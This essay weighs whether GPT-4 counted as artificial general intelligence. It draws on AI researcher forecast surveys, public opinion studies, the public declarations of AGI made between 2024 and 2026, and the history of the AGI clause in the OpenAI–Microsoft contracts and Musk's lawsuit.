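Metaculus's question set lower expectations by including the word "weakly". Its four criteria were chosen because a system that could meet all of them could probably do many other things, so they are weaker evidence when a different model has met each one. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points to the more basic problem that people can always dispute which tasks count and which humans set the standard. Writing a test early fixes both choices, but people can still disagree with them.

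Nilsson's test is harder to dismiss because it measures almost directly whether machines can do people's jobs. If machines could do nearly every job, people might still deny that they were intelligent, but they could not say that the test had missed what mattered about them. Apart from failures caused by its lack of a body, GPT-4 also failed this test more clearly than the others.

The Turing test is somewhat more relevant to the public meaning of AGI than its critics suggest. Public First's respondents named conversation more often than any other sign of human-level intelligence, and GPT-4 could hold a conversation. But Turing didn't intend his test to capture the ordinary meaning of a word. He thought it absurd to settle the meaning of "think" with a Gallup poll, so he replaced the question of whether machines can think with one that an experiment could answer.

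## How expectations of AGI moved

People who complain that the goalposts for AGI have moved may mean any of three changes. A researcher who once expected AGI in 2060 may now expect it in 2035. Someone who used to require good conversation may now require a lasting memory as well. And people who once marvelled at a phone that translates menus may have stopped noticing it. Only the second change is a change in the standard. The researcher may be using the same definition as before, and the people with the phones may never have thought that translation was enough for AGI.

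### The dates researchers gave

Forecasts from different years must use the same definition to show how the expected date has moved. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) comes closest to meeting this condition. It reports answers to nearly identical questions put to published AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, following a similar survey in 2016. One question asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is stricter than any of the four readings of AGI. A separate group estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

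| Survey | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Each researcher supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, so that *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that person *i* gives to the milestone arriving by year *t*. They then averaged the curves of all *n* people:

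*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

The table gives the years in which *F*(*t*) reaches one half. Averaging the curves rather than the dates keeps a few people who expect a 500-year wait from dominating the result.

The forecast date for machines being able to do every task hardly changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys, which probably explains much of the change. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest. After seeing GPT-4, the researchers as a group still gave machines only a 10% chance of meeting this very high standard by 2027.

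The wording of the question affected forecasts far more than the year in which it was asked. In 2023, the forecast dates for machines that could do every task and machines that could do every job were 69 years apart, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why. One possible reason is that people asked about occupations first had to consider specific jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and think of one that would be among the last to be automated. Forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. People who named a year for a given probability put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

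Comparisons with older surveys have a similar problem. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median estimate was an even chance by 2040–2050 of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The 2061 date from the 2016 survey makes researchers look as if they had become more pessimistic, but Müller and Bostrom asked about a much lower standard, close to the ordinary-person reading of AGI.

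Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers in late 2019 and got a forecast of 2060 for machines that could do all or almost all human tasks (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They also resurveyed some people from the 2016 survey, whose forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small to rule out chance. So there is no sign that researchers were steadily moving the date earlier before ChatGPT.

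Forecasts for particular abilities moved less than the headline date. Of the 32 tasks that Grace and colleagues included in both 2022 and 2023, researchers moved 21 earlier and 11 later, with an average shift of one year earlier. Compared with 2016, they gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks. This may partly be because the survey kept tasks that machines could arguably do already, and researchers asked how many years remained couldn't easily give a date in the past.

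Experts also disagreed widely about particular abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 81%. Faisal mentions in *ARC Prize 2026* that Levent Alpöge proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in 2026. The forecasting review also warns that people optimistic about AI may be more likely to work in the field and so to be surveyed.

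More recent forecasts have mostly shifted toward faster progress. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute again asked its regular panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, how much AI would have changed society by 2040. The scale put credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups had raised their expectations in about nine months.

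### What Americans thought possible

The polls from 2023 cannot show how the public's expectations changed, because each measured opinion only once. Jason Jones and Steven Skiena of Stony Brook University surveyed nearly 500 American adults in March 2021 and a different group of about the same size in April 2023. *What does the American public really think of AI?*, a news release about their study, describes three questions about a computer system able to do any intellectual task a human can: whether people could build it, whether they should, and whether it should have the same rights as a human being.

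Americans believed more strongly in 2023 than in 2021 that AGI was achievable, and they were more firmly against giving it human rights. They were weakly in favour of building it both times, with no significant change. Jones and Skiena supplied the definition of AGI, so the stronger belief that it was achievable is probably not due to a change in what people took the term to mean. It could be partly due to a change in who answered. Google had closed the survey service used in 2021, so Jones and Skiena recruited the second group through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and such people may be more comfortable with technology. They planned to repeat the survey on Prolific in spring 2024, which would avoid this problem.

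Opposition to AI rights grew along with belief in AI. If people had simply become more generous towards AI as it improved, support for rights should have grown too.

### Abilities that stop counting

Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler described what others later named the AI effect, the habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it. People usually quote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, but in his *CV* he corrects this to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The misquotation is only about what engineers call their work, and little is lost if software that reads printed text is no longer called AI. Tesler's own version is about people who consider intelligence unique to humans and therefore conclude that whatever a machine or an animal does must be something else, which makes AGI impossible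 by definition.

Chess is the standard example. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people gave chess less weight as a sign of intelligence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that we do this to protect our distinctiveness, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. But people also had a good reason to change their minds, because, as Chollet noted, machines can play chess well without any general ability.

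*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how two Stanford psychologists, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, tested whether news about AI changes what people consider essential to being human. They listed 20 attributes. AI shared ten of them to some extent, such as using language, using logic, remembering things and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs, being moral and feeling love. 200 people confirmed the division, although they rated humans as more capable on all 20, including "doing computations".

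Santoro and Monin then had about 800 other people read an article. Half read about the "artificial intelligence revolution" and half about how remarkable trees are. Everyone then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. In another experiment, the researchers merely told people that AI was improving, and got the same result.

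Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would downgrade the attributes shared with AI, but this did not happen. People who read about AI considered logic and language just as essential as those who did not. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they report the same pattern across four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants, all conducted before ChatGPT made language models famous.

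These results support only part of the popular story. The participants put more weight on what machines could not do, but contrary to Tesler's sentence, they did not dismiss what machines could do. Someone who did the same with AGI would keep the old requirements and add new ones. But Santoro and Monin asked about being human rather than being intelligent, and most published definitions of AGI have nothing to do with love or spirituality. Their participants also answered soon after reading a single article. Monin thinks years of such news have probably had a larger effect. That is plausible, but people might equally get used to it.

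### Whether there was a standard to move

Anyone who says that the standard for AGI has risen has to show that an earlier standard existed. In an online argument, one participant claimed that people in 2010 would have recognised today's language models as AGI, and that the definition changed once such models existed. Another participant checked the original sources and found no definition clear enough to have changed.

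Goertzel and Pennachin admitted in their 2007 book that general intelligence was not fully well defined. They loosely described AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that could solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones their makers had not foreseen. Legg and Hutter's mathematical treatment of intelligence from the same year set no threshold for counting as generally intelligent. The clearest standard the objector could find, which language models had not met, was Nilsson's demand for a system that could learn any human job. A 2014 review of the field adopted it for lack of a better one.

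The first participant answered that the key had always been generality. A system would be AGI if, like a person, it could play chess, talk about chess, get bored of it and move on to Descartes. The participant also pointed out that recent models score above 100, the human average, on IQ tests. That is a poor argument, because in 2003 a student project of about 960 lines of code beat the human average on some IQ tests, even though all it could do was recognise the common types of question.

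The objector has better documentary evidence. GPT-4 would have struggled to meet even the loose wording of 2007, since a model that declares more than half of the feasible website tasks impossible doesn't understand itself very well. But the first participant is surely right that some people used "AGI" to mean breadth alone, and Demski remembered it similarly. Both usages existed in 2010, so people can now sincerely remember different standards.

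Thought experiments about the past are weaker evidence than documents. Scientific American reports a friend's argument that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. They might well have at first, but an employer from 1995 who hired GPT-4 would have found after a week that it remembered nothing about the job. First reactions show how impressive a system is, and people can be very impressed by one that falls short of their own standard.

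Recollections have a similar weakness. *AGI is Here* lists four abilities that its writer would "probably" have required of an AGI in 2018: thinking in novel ways, planning, achieving goals, and being flexible enough to attempt most human tasks in a meaningful way. The writer may be remembering accurately, but he wrote the list in 2026, when he already knew what the models could do.

### Lowering the bar and raising it

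Critics accuse enthusiasts of lowering the bar for AGI, and some good examples support them. On Wikipedia, the requirement to match people at "any" intellectual task was loosened to "virtually all" cognitive tasks. *AGI is Here* asks only for "minimum viable AGI" and concedes that people usually meant more. In *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024), the neurologist Steven Novella says experts could either "downgrade" the term to cover versatile language models and invent a new one for human-level thought, or reserve AGI for systems that truly understand the world.

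Enthusiasts reply that sceptics keep raising the bar. Scientific American jokes that machines now have to do doctoral mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make fortunes on the stock market, which hardly any human can do. Hassabis's test, which requires a system to rediscover general relativity, is a real demand of this kind. The magazine also suggests that the concept of AGI itself emerged because people raised the bar after each success, but the history doesn't fit this very well. Gubrud's definition dates from 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, and it already required a machine that could replace a human brain in almost any industrial or military operation, so people who demanded that much of GPT-4 were using one of the oldest standards available.

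Much of the apparent movement may come from people examining old definitions closely for the first time. While AGI was decades away, it made no practical difference whether it had to do "most" tasks or "any" task. One commenter on *AGI is Here* compares this to asking the way to your house, which has a simple answer from across the city but not from the garden.

### The declarations of 2024 to 2026

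From late 2024, several people said that AGI had arrived, including the academics who wrote in *Nature* in February 2026.

| Date | Speaker | System | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Vahid Kazemi of OpenAI | o1 | Better than most people at most tasks |
| April 2025 | Tyler Cowen, economist | o3 | As smart as he expected AGI to be |
| January 2026 | Robin Sloan, novelist and programmer | GPT-3, in retrospect | One model could do many different things |
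| February 2026 | A writer on the web forum LessWrong | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 | They reason, plan, pursue goals and can attempt most tasks |
| March 2026 | Jensen Huang of Nvidia | AI agents such as OpenClaw | Their popularity |
| September 2026 | Greg Brockman of OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | It solves old mathematical problems and is useful in work and daily life |
| September 2026 | Jensen Huang of Nvidia | GPT-6 Astra | No definition or test |

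Kazemi said that OpenAI's models were "better than most humans at most tasks", not better than any human at any task. Novella grants that the claim is "somewhat reasonable" on that definition, though neither man counted the tasks. He objects that language models only recombine what people have written, and that they break down outside familiar territory. The first objection is weaker, because people also learn most of what they know from others.

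In Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), posted the day OpenAI released o3, Cowen told readers to ask the model lots of questions and then consider "just how much smarter was I expecting AGI to be?" He dismissed benchmarks and said he knows AGI when he sees it. The next day, in a passage quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics, but acknowledged that quite simple questions could still trick it. He didn't mind if others refused to call it AGI.

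Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, called Cowen's argument that o3 was AGI "half-assed" and complained that Cowen rarely mentions prominent sceptics. That omission doesn't make Cowen wrong about o3. A bigger problem is that asking a chatbot questions tests what it does best, and would never reveal whether it could learn a job. Narayanan and Kapoor were milder, writing in AI Snake Oil that it wasn't crazy to think o3 was AGI, but that this reflected more on AGI than on o3. Ethan Mollick, whom Willison (2025) quotes, called o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 "Jagged AGI", meaning they were superhuman in some areas and too unreliable in others to use without human expertise.

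Unlike the other sources, Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, puts the decisive moment in 2020. He thinks the important word is "general", and Brown and colleagues' paper on GPT-3 showed that a single model could do a wide range of language tasks. He imagines showing the models of 2026 to those researchers just after they published, and has no doubt they would say they had built AGI. He accepts that the models still have severe limitations. Their generality is "immediate", whereas a diligent human has an "eventual" generality that comes from persistence. Eventual generality is a fair description of what GPT-4 lacked, but Sloan does not think AGI requires it.

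The LessWrong declaration drew mixed replies. One commenter pointed out that *AGI is Here* gave no examples to show that the models met its criteria. Another thought the models had many skills that reinforced one another in programming, but doubted they would do well enough outside programming and mathematics. The writer, who was alarmed and wanted to explain why, admitted that he had not tried to make a rigorous argument.

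At a press briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). His reason for believing this was that such models were solving century-old mathematical problems and could also help the economy and people's personal lives (Formosa Deportiva, *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

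OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares the model with the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter. Astra scored 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating work with several steps. Without human scores for comparison, these figures can't show whether Astra outperforms people, but it left many tasks undone.

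Astra's best-known result also depended on the test set-up. It scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard test, which removed that reasoning after every move. A person playing the games would remember what they had just tried, so the higher figure is arguably the fairer one. ARC Prize said the result was not proof of AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

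Huang followed on 6 September. He had already declared AGI in March, when he pointed to the success of OpenClaw and suggested that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that on an earnings call in August he called AGI a senseless milestone and said it had already arrived for certain tasks. Marcus objected in September that Huang had not defined the term. Huang's statements from that year support this objection, since it is hard to see what single standard would fit all three.

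### What a later date implies about GPT-4

These declarations seem to count against GPT-4 having been AGI. Most of the speakers were eager to announce AGI, yet they did so only after they had been able to use GPT-4 for at least 20 months. The most striking case is Brockman, the president of OpenAI, who expects people to look back and date AGI to "about this time", three and a half years after his own company built GPT-4.

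The pattern is weaker than it looks. Most people who thought that GPT-4 or its contemporaries were AGI had already said so, as Agüera y Arcas, Norvig and Demski did. That left the people GPT-4 had not convinced to declare AGI in 2025 or 2026. People also tend to make these declarations after a product launch, so the model they name is often just the one in the news. Kazemi said that AGI had "already" arrived and that o1 made this clearer, which doesn't rule out that an earlier model was AGI too. Sloan dated AGI to 2020, so GPT-4 would also count.

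The reasons are more informative than the dates. By Sloan's standard, GPT-4 was clearly AGI. By Kazemi's, it was a borderline case, because it beat most people on many exams but did worse than them on simple puzzles and errands. Cowen's test depends on what each person expected, so two people could use GPT-4 for an hour and reach opposite conclusions. GPT-4 does badly on the LessWrong writer's list, because it planned poorly even with a few blocks. That writer considered whether he should have made his declaration sooner, but the earliest candidates he mentioned were from 2025. If the standard is solving long-standing mathematical problems, GPT-4 was far from meeting it, since it finished near the bottom in a school contest.

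### Who gains from a declaration

Kazemi worked for the company whose model he praised, and Brockman was launching a product. Huang's company made the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 of them and that 400,000 more were on the way. Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI very poorly defined and "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Siegler concluded that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term.

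Money can also be a reason not to declare AGI. Sloan suspects that the industry likes an "ever-receding goal" because it can always ask for a little more money and electricity to reach it. He wants outsiders to announce that AGI is here so that companies have to explain what comes next. Investors keep funding AI companies while AGI seems close, but the companies can also profit from saying it has arrived, because that gives customers a reason to buy the newest model.

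The LessWrong writer hoped that the word "AGI" would frighten people into pressing governments for action on safety. A reader replied that constant alarms had driven people away from the forum. Cowen expected little to happen. He predicted that share prices would barely move, because investors already knew that AI was advancing quickly, and that people would need a long time to learn to use AGI properly.

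## GPT-4 as AGI in law and contract

From 2019 to 2026, OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft gave the term AGI a commercial value. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had a licence to use its technology, but not AGI. In February 2024 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked a California court to declare that GPT-4 was AGI and that Microsoft therefore had no right to it. No judge or jury ever ruled on that. In the meantime the two companies rewrote their AGI terms until the terms seemed to have no practical effect.

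### A licence that stopped short of AGI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft got an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020. OpenAI wrote on its website that AGI "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". It used its Charter's definition of AGI, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and added that its board "determines when we've attained AGI".

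The exclusion suited OpenAI's stated mission as a non-profit, which was that AGI should benefit all of humanity. That would have been hard to achieve if OpenAI had already sold AGI to one customer. Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost. *Sam Altman is ‘perverting’ OpenAI’s mission, Elon Musk claims in lawsuit* (Chan, Beaty and O'Brien, 2024) described a licence that would expire once OpenAI achieved AGI. Under the website's wording, Microsoft would have kept GPT-3 and lost only the AGI.

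Even this first version depended on the board's judgement as well as the definition, because nobody had said how to measure "most" work or how autonomous a "highly autonomous" system had to be.

### What Musk alleged

Musk filed his *Complaint* (2024) in San Francisco on 29 February. He said he had given OpenAI more than $44 million between 2016 and 2020 in return for a "Founding Agreement" to develop AGI for humanity's benefit and share the technology openly. He pieced this agreement together from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and emails rather than a single signed contract, and a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission* (2024) doubted that a court would enforce it. Musk alleged that OpenAI broke the agreement by keeping GPT-4's design secret and letting Microsoft build the model into Office.

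He defined AGI as "a machine having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human", and contrasted it with Deep Blue, which he called a one-trick pony. This is close to the generality reading, though "like a human" could also mean the machine has to be as good as a human. In the next paragraph, he warned about a machine that could solve "nearly any task better than we can", which is a much higher standard.

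Musk then alleged that GPT-4 "is an AGI algorithm". He made the allegation "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when a plaintiff thinks something is true but has no direct knowledge of it. His evidence was of two kinds:

- Exam results. Musk cited GPT-4's high percentiles on the bar exam and the GRE's verbal section, as well as a score of 77% on an advanced exam for sommeliers, and concluded that it was "better at reasoning than average humans".
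- The "sparks" paper. Researchers at Microsoft, the company with the most to lose from such a finding, had written that GPT-4 "attains a form of general intelligence".

The exam scores and the Microsoft researchers' description of GPT-4 are both weaker evidence of AGI than they look. The exams mostly reward knowledge, and GPT-4 did far worse than ordinary people on simple reasoning puzzles. The sommelier score was for wine theory, which a model can learn by reading. The description Musk's lawyers quoted from the Microsoft researchers also called GPT-4 incomplete, and a judge might well have asked whether an incomplete system counts as AGI.

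A bigger problem was that Musk's definition differed from the one on OpenAI's website. He came closest to OpenAI's when he wrote that GPT-4 was superior to humans "on a wide variety of economically valuable tasks". But OpenAI's definition required AGI to be superior on "most" such tasks and to be autonomous, and he didn't mention autonomy there. GPT-4 could be AGI by Musk's definition and still be far from the kind of AGI that, according to the website, Microsoft couldn't have.

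Musk also asked the court to rule on Q*, an unreleased OpenAI project known only from news reports. He said it had "an even stronger claim to AGI" than GPT-4, but admitted it was not clear what Q* was.

### Why Musk went to court instead of the board

The licence left it to OpenAI's board to decide when the company had reached AGI, and Musk argued that the board could no longer decide this honestly. The board had dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors left. Musk alleged that Altman and Microsoft had picked their replacements, and that the new directors lacked the expertise to recognise AGI and had strong reasons not to. He predicted that this board would keep putting off the finding that AGI had been reached.

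If the court had agreed with Musk, GPT-4 would have fallen outside Microsoft's licence. He separately asked for orders requiring OpenAI to make its research and technology available to the public and to stop using its assets for Microsoft's financial benefit. He promised to give any damages to charity.

But Musk had also founded a rival AI company, xAI, in 2023. A ruling in his favour could have cut OpenAI off from its main source of income and let xAI study how GPT-4 worked. He therefore had as much reason to use a generous definition of AGI as OpenAI had to use a strict one, though this doesn't show that his argument was wrong.

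It is also unclear what a ruling would have achieved at that stage. Musk was asking the court to interpret a licence between OpenAI and Microsoft, but he was not a party to it and had not sued Microsoft.

### OpenAI's answer

In a March 2024 filing, OpenAI's lawyers called the lawsuit "frivolous" and "incoherent" (Fortune, 2024) and portrayed it as a ruse to get the company's technology. OpenAI denied that GPT-4 was AGI. Altman had said he expected AGI only in four to five years, according to Bloomberg Government.

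The denial saved OpenAI a great deal of trouble with Microsoft, but OpenAI had already said before the lawsuit, when it announced GPT-4, that the model was less capable than people in many real-world situations.

### How the question dropped out of the case

Musk withdrew the state lawsuit in June 2024 and sued again in federal court on 5 August. In the federal *Complaint* (2024), he asked the judge to declare Microsoft's licence void or, if it was valid, to declare that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and OpenAI's other next-generation language models were AGI and so outside it. SiliconANGLE (2024) pointed out that Microsoft would then lose access to GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest model at the time.

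By August, Musk was using the claim that GPT-4 was AGI only as a fallback, and he had also softened his account of the facts. In February he had written that OpenAI had "reached the threshold of AGI". Near the start of the August complaint, he wrote that OpenAI's technology had "approached transformative AGI", although his request to the judge still treated the models as AGI.

On 14 November 2024, Musk, former OpenAI director Shivon Zilis and xAI filed *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024), which added Microsoft as a defendant. Its 26 claims included fraud, breach of charitable trust and violations of competition law. The plaintiffs kept Musk's definition of AGI almost word for word but no longer asked for a ruling that any model met it. They complained instead that OpenAI's board had "made no such finding", which gave Microsoft "unfettered access" to the company's technology.

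They did not explain the change. One likely reason is that the new claims were easier to argue. Musk could point out that the board had made no finding without having to prove that GPT-4 was AGI. That proof would have required a definition that the judge accepted and expert witnesses to apply it, and OpenAI could have called just as many experts to disagree. By then, Musk and Zilis were also more concerned with OpenAI's plan to become a fully for-profit company, and their case against that plan did not depend on how intelligent GPT-4 was.

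The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury deliberated for about two hours on 18 May and found that Musk had sued too late. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit origins (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot (Fortune, 2026).

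The case had moved so far from GPT-4 that the jury decided it on events from before the model's release. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for the three claims the jury considered as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. The jurors found that any harm to Musk had come before those dates, the latest of which was seven months before OpenAI released GPT-4.

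Musk said after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. xAI was also pursuing an appeal there in the summer of 2026, but in a different lawsuit, about trade secrets. Even if Musk won his appeal, the courts would probably not return to GPT-4's status, because the appeal would be about timing and he had dropped his request for a ruling on AGI in 2024. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* observes that a verdict on a time limit is about "timing, not purpose". The verdict is even less informative about AGI, because the jury was never asked to consider it.

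### AGI as $100 billion in profits

Musk relied on the definition on OpenAI's website, but the contract seems to have defined AGI very differently. In December 2024, the technology news outlet The Information described an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

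The sum makes financial sense because OpenAI had capped its early investors' returns at a fixed multiple of their investment. Under the 2023 agreement, Microsoft would therefore lose its rights only when OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay those investors the maximum.

The profit definition of AGI has little to do with intelligence, though. A narrow system that only designed medicines could earn $100 billion if the medicines sold well. A system that could do everything a typical adult can do might never earn that much if several competitors sold equally good ones for little more than they cost to run. Profit also depends on the price of chips and electricity, which can change while the model stays the same.

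GPT-4 was far below the threshold of $100 billion in profits. OpenAI reportedly had $1.6 billion in revenue in 2023, a figure that Musk and Zilis cite. Even with no costs, the company would have needed more than 62 years at that rate to reach the threshold. The agreement referred to the ability to make the profits, not to profits already made, so OpenAI could in theory have argued from a forecast. But it would have been very hard to argue that GPT-4 alone could earn so much.

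If The Information's account is right, OpenAI gave the public one definition of AGI and Microsoft another. Musk's request might have failed for that reason alone, because a judge applying the contract would have had to ask how much money GPT-4 could make, however impressive Musk found its exam results.

### A panel of experts

On 28 October 2025 the companies announced new terms, under which OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. If it declared AGI, "an independent expert panel" would have to verify the claim (Microsoft, 2025).

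Less now depended on the answer. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any models that came after AGI. Verified AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* adds that Microsoft could now pursue AGI without OpenAI. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had to stay under a limit on computing power, which can also be measured without agreeing on what intelligence is.

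Under the announced terms, the panel acted only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early but couldn't make OpenAI declare it at all. It therefore didn't address Musk's earlier worry that OpenAI's board would put off declaring AGI forever to please Microsoft. The $100 billion threshold didn't address it either. Both terms protected Microsoft from an early declaration, which suggests that this was the risk its negotiators took seriously.

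A panel also needs a standard to apply. In February 2026 the companies said that the "contractual definition of AGI" had not changed, but did not say what it was. If it was still the profit threshold, the panel would have needed financial expertise more than AI expertise.

### The end of the clause

On 27 April 2026 the companies changed the agreement again. Microsoft's licence still ran until 2032 but was no longer exclusive. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the technology site The Verge both took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer had any effect. Musk arrived at the courthouse in Oakland the next day.

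| Terms | What counted as AGI | Who or what decided | What Microsoft stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Rights to AGI |
| 2023, as reported | The ability to make about $100 billion in profits | A financial forecast | Rights to AGI |
| October 2025 | A definition the companies did not announce | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Exclusivity, research methods and revenue share |
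| April 2026 | No longer relevant | Fixed dates and a cap on payments | Nothing |

When Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026, he could do so without starting a dispute over Microsoft's rights. A year earlier, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have put Microsoft's licence in question.

### What a definition needs before anyone can enforce it

OpenAI and Microsoft had more reason than almost anyone to define AGI precisely, and they could afford any expert. As far as the public record shows, they never wrote a more precise description of what an AGI can do. Instead, they agreed first on a sum of money, then on people to ask, and finally on dates.

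People mature gradually and at different ages, but most countries similarly set legal adulthood at eighteen because courts could not practically assess the maturity of everyone who signs a contract. The $100 billion threshold is no evidence of what ordinary people meant by AGI, just as the legal age does not define what they mean by "grown-up". Hardly anyone outside the two companies could have known about the threshold in 2023.

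When a large amount of money depended on whether a system was AGI, OpenAI agreed to use something other than its own economic definition. This counts against the idea that the economic reading is the rigorous one, though people often quote OpenAI's definition because it looks more exact than "about as capable as a typical adult".

Musk's complaint is slightly better evidence of the public meaning, because his lawyers had to explain AGI to a judge who might never have heard of it. They defined it as a broad, humanlike range of abilities and cited exam results that impress people who know how hard the exams are. But they were looking for a definition that GPT-4 would meet, and they stopped relying on it within nine months.
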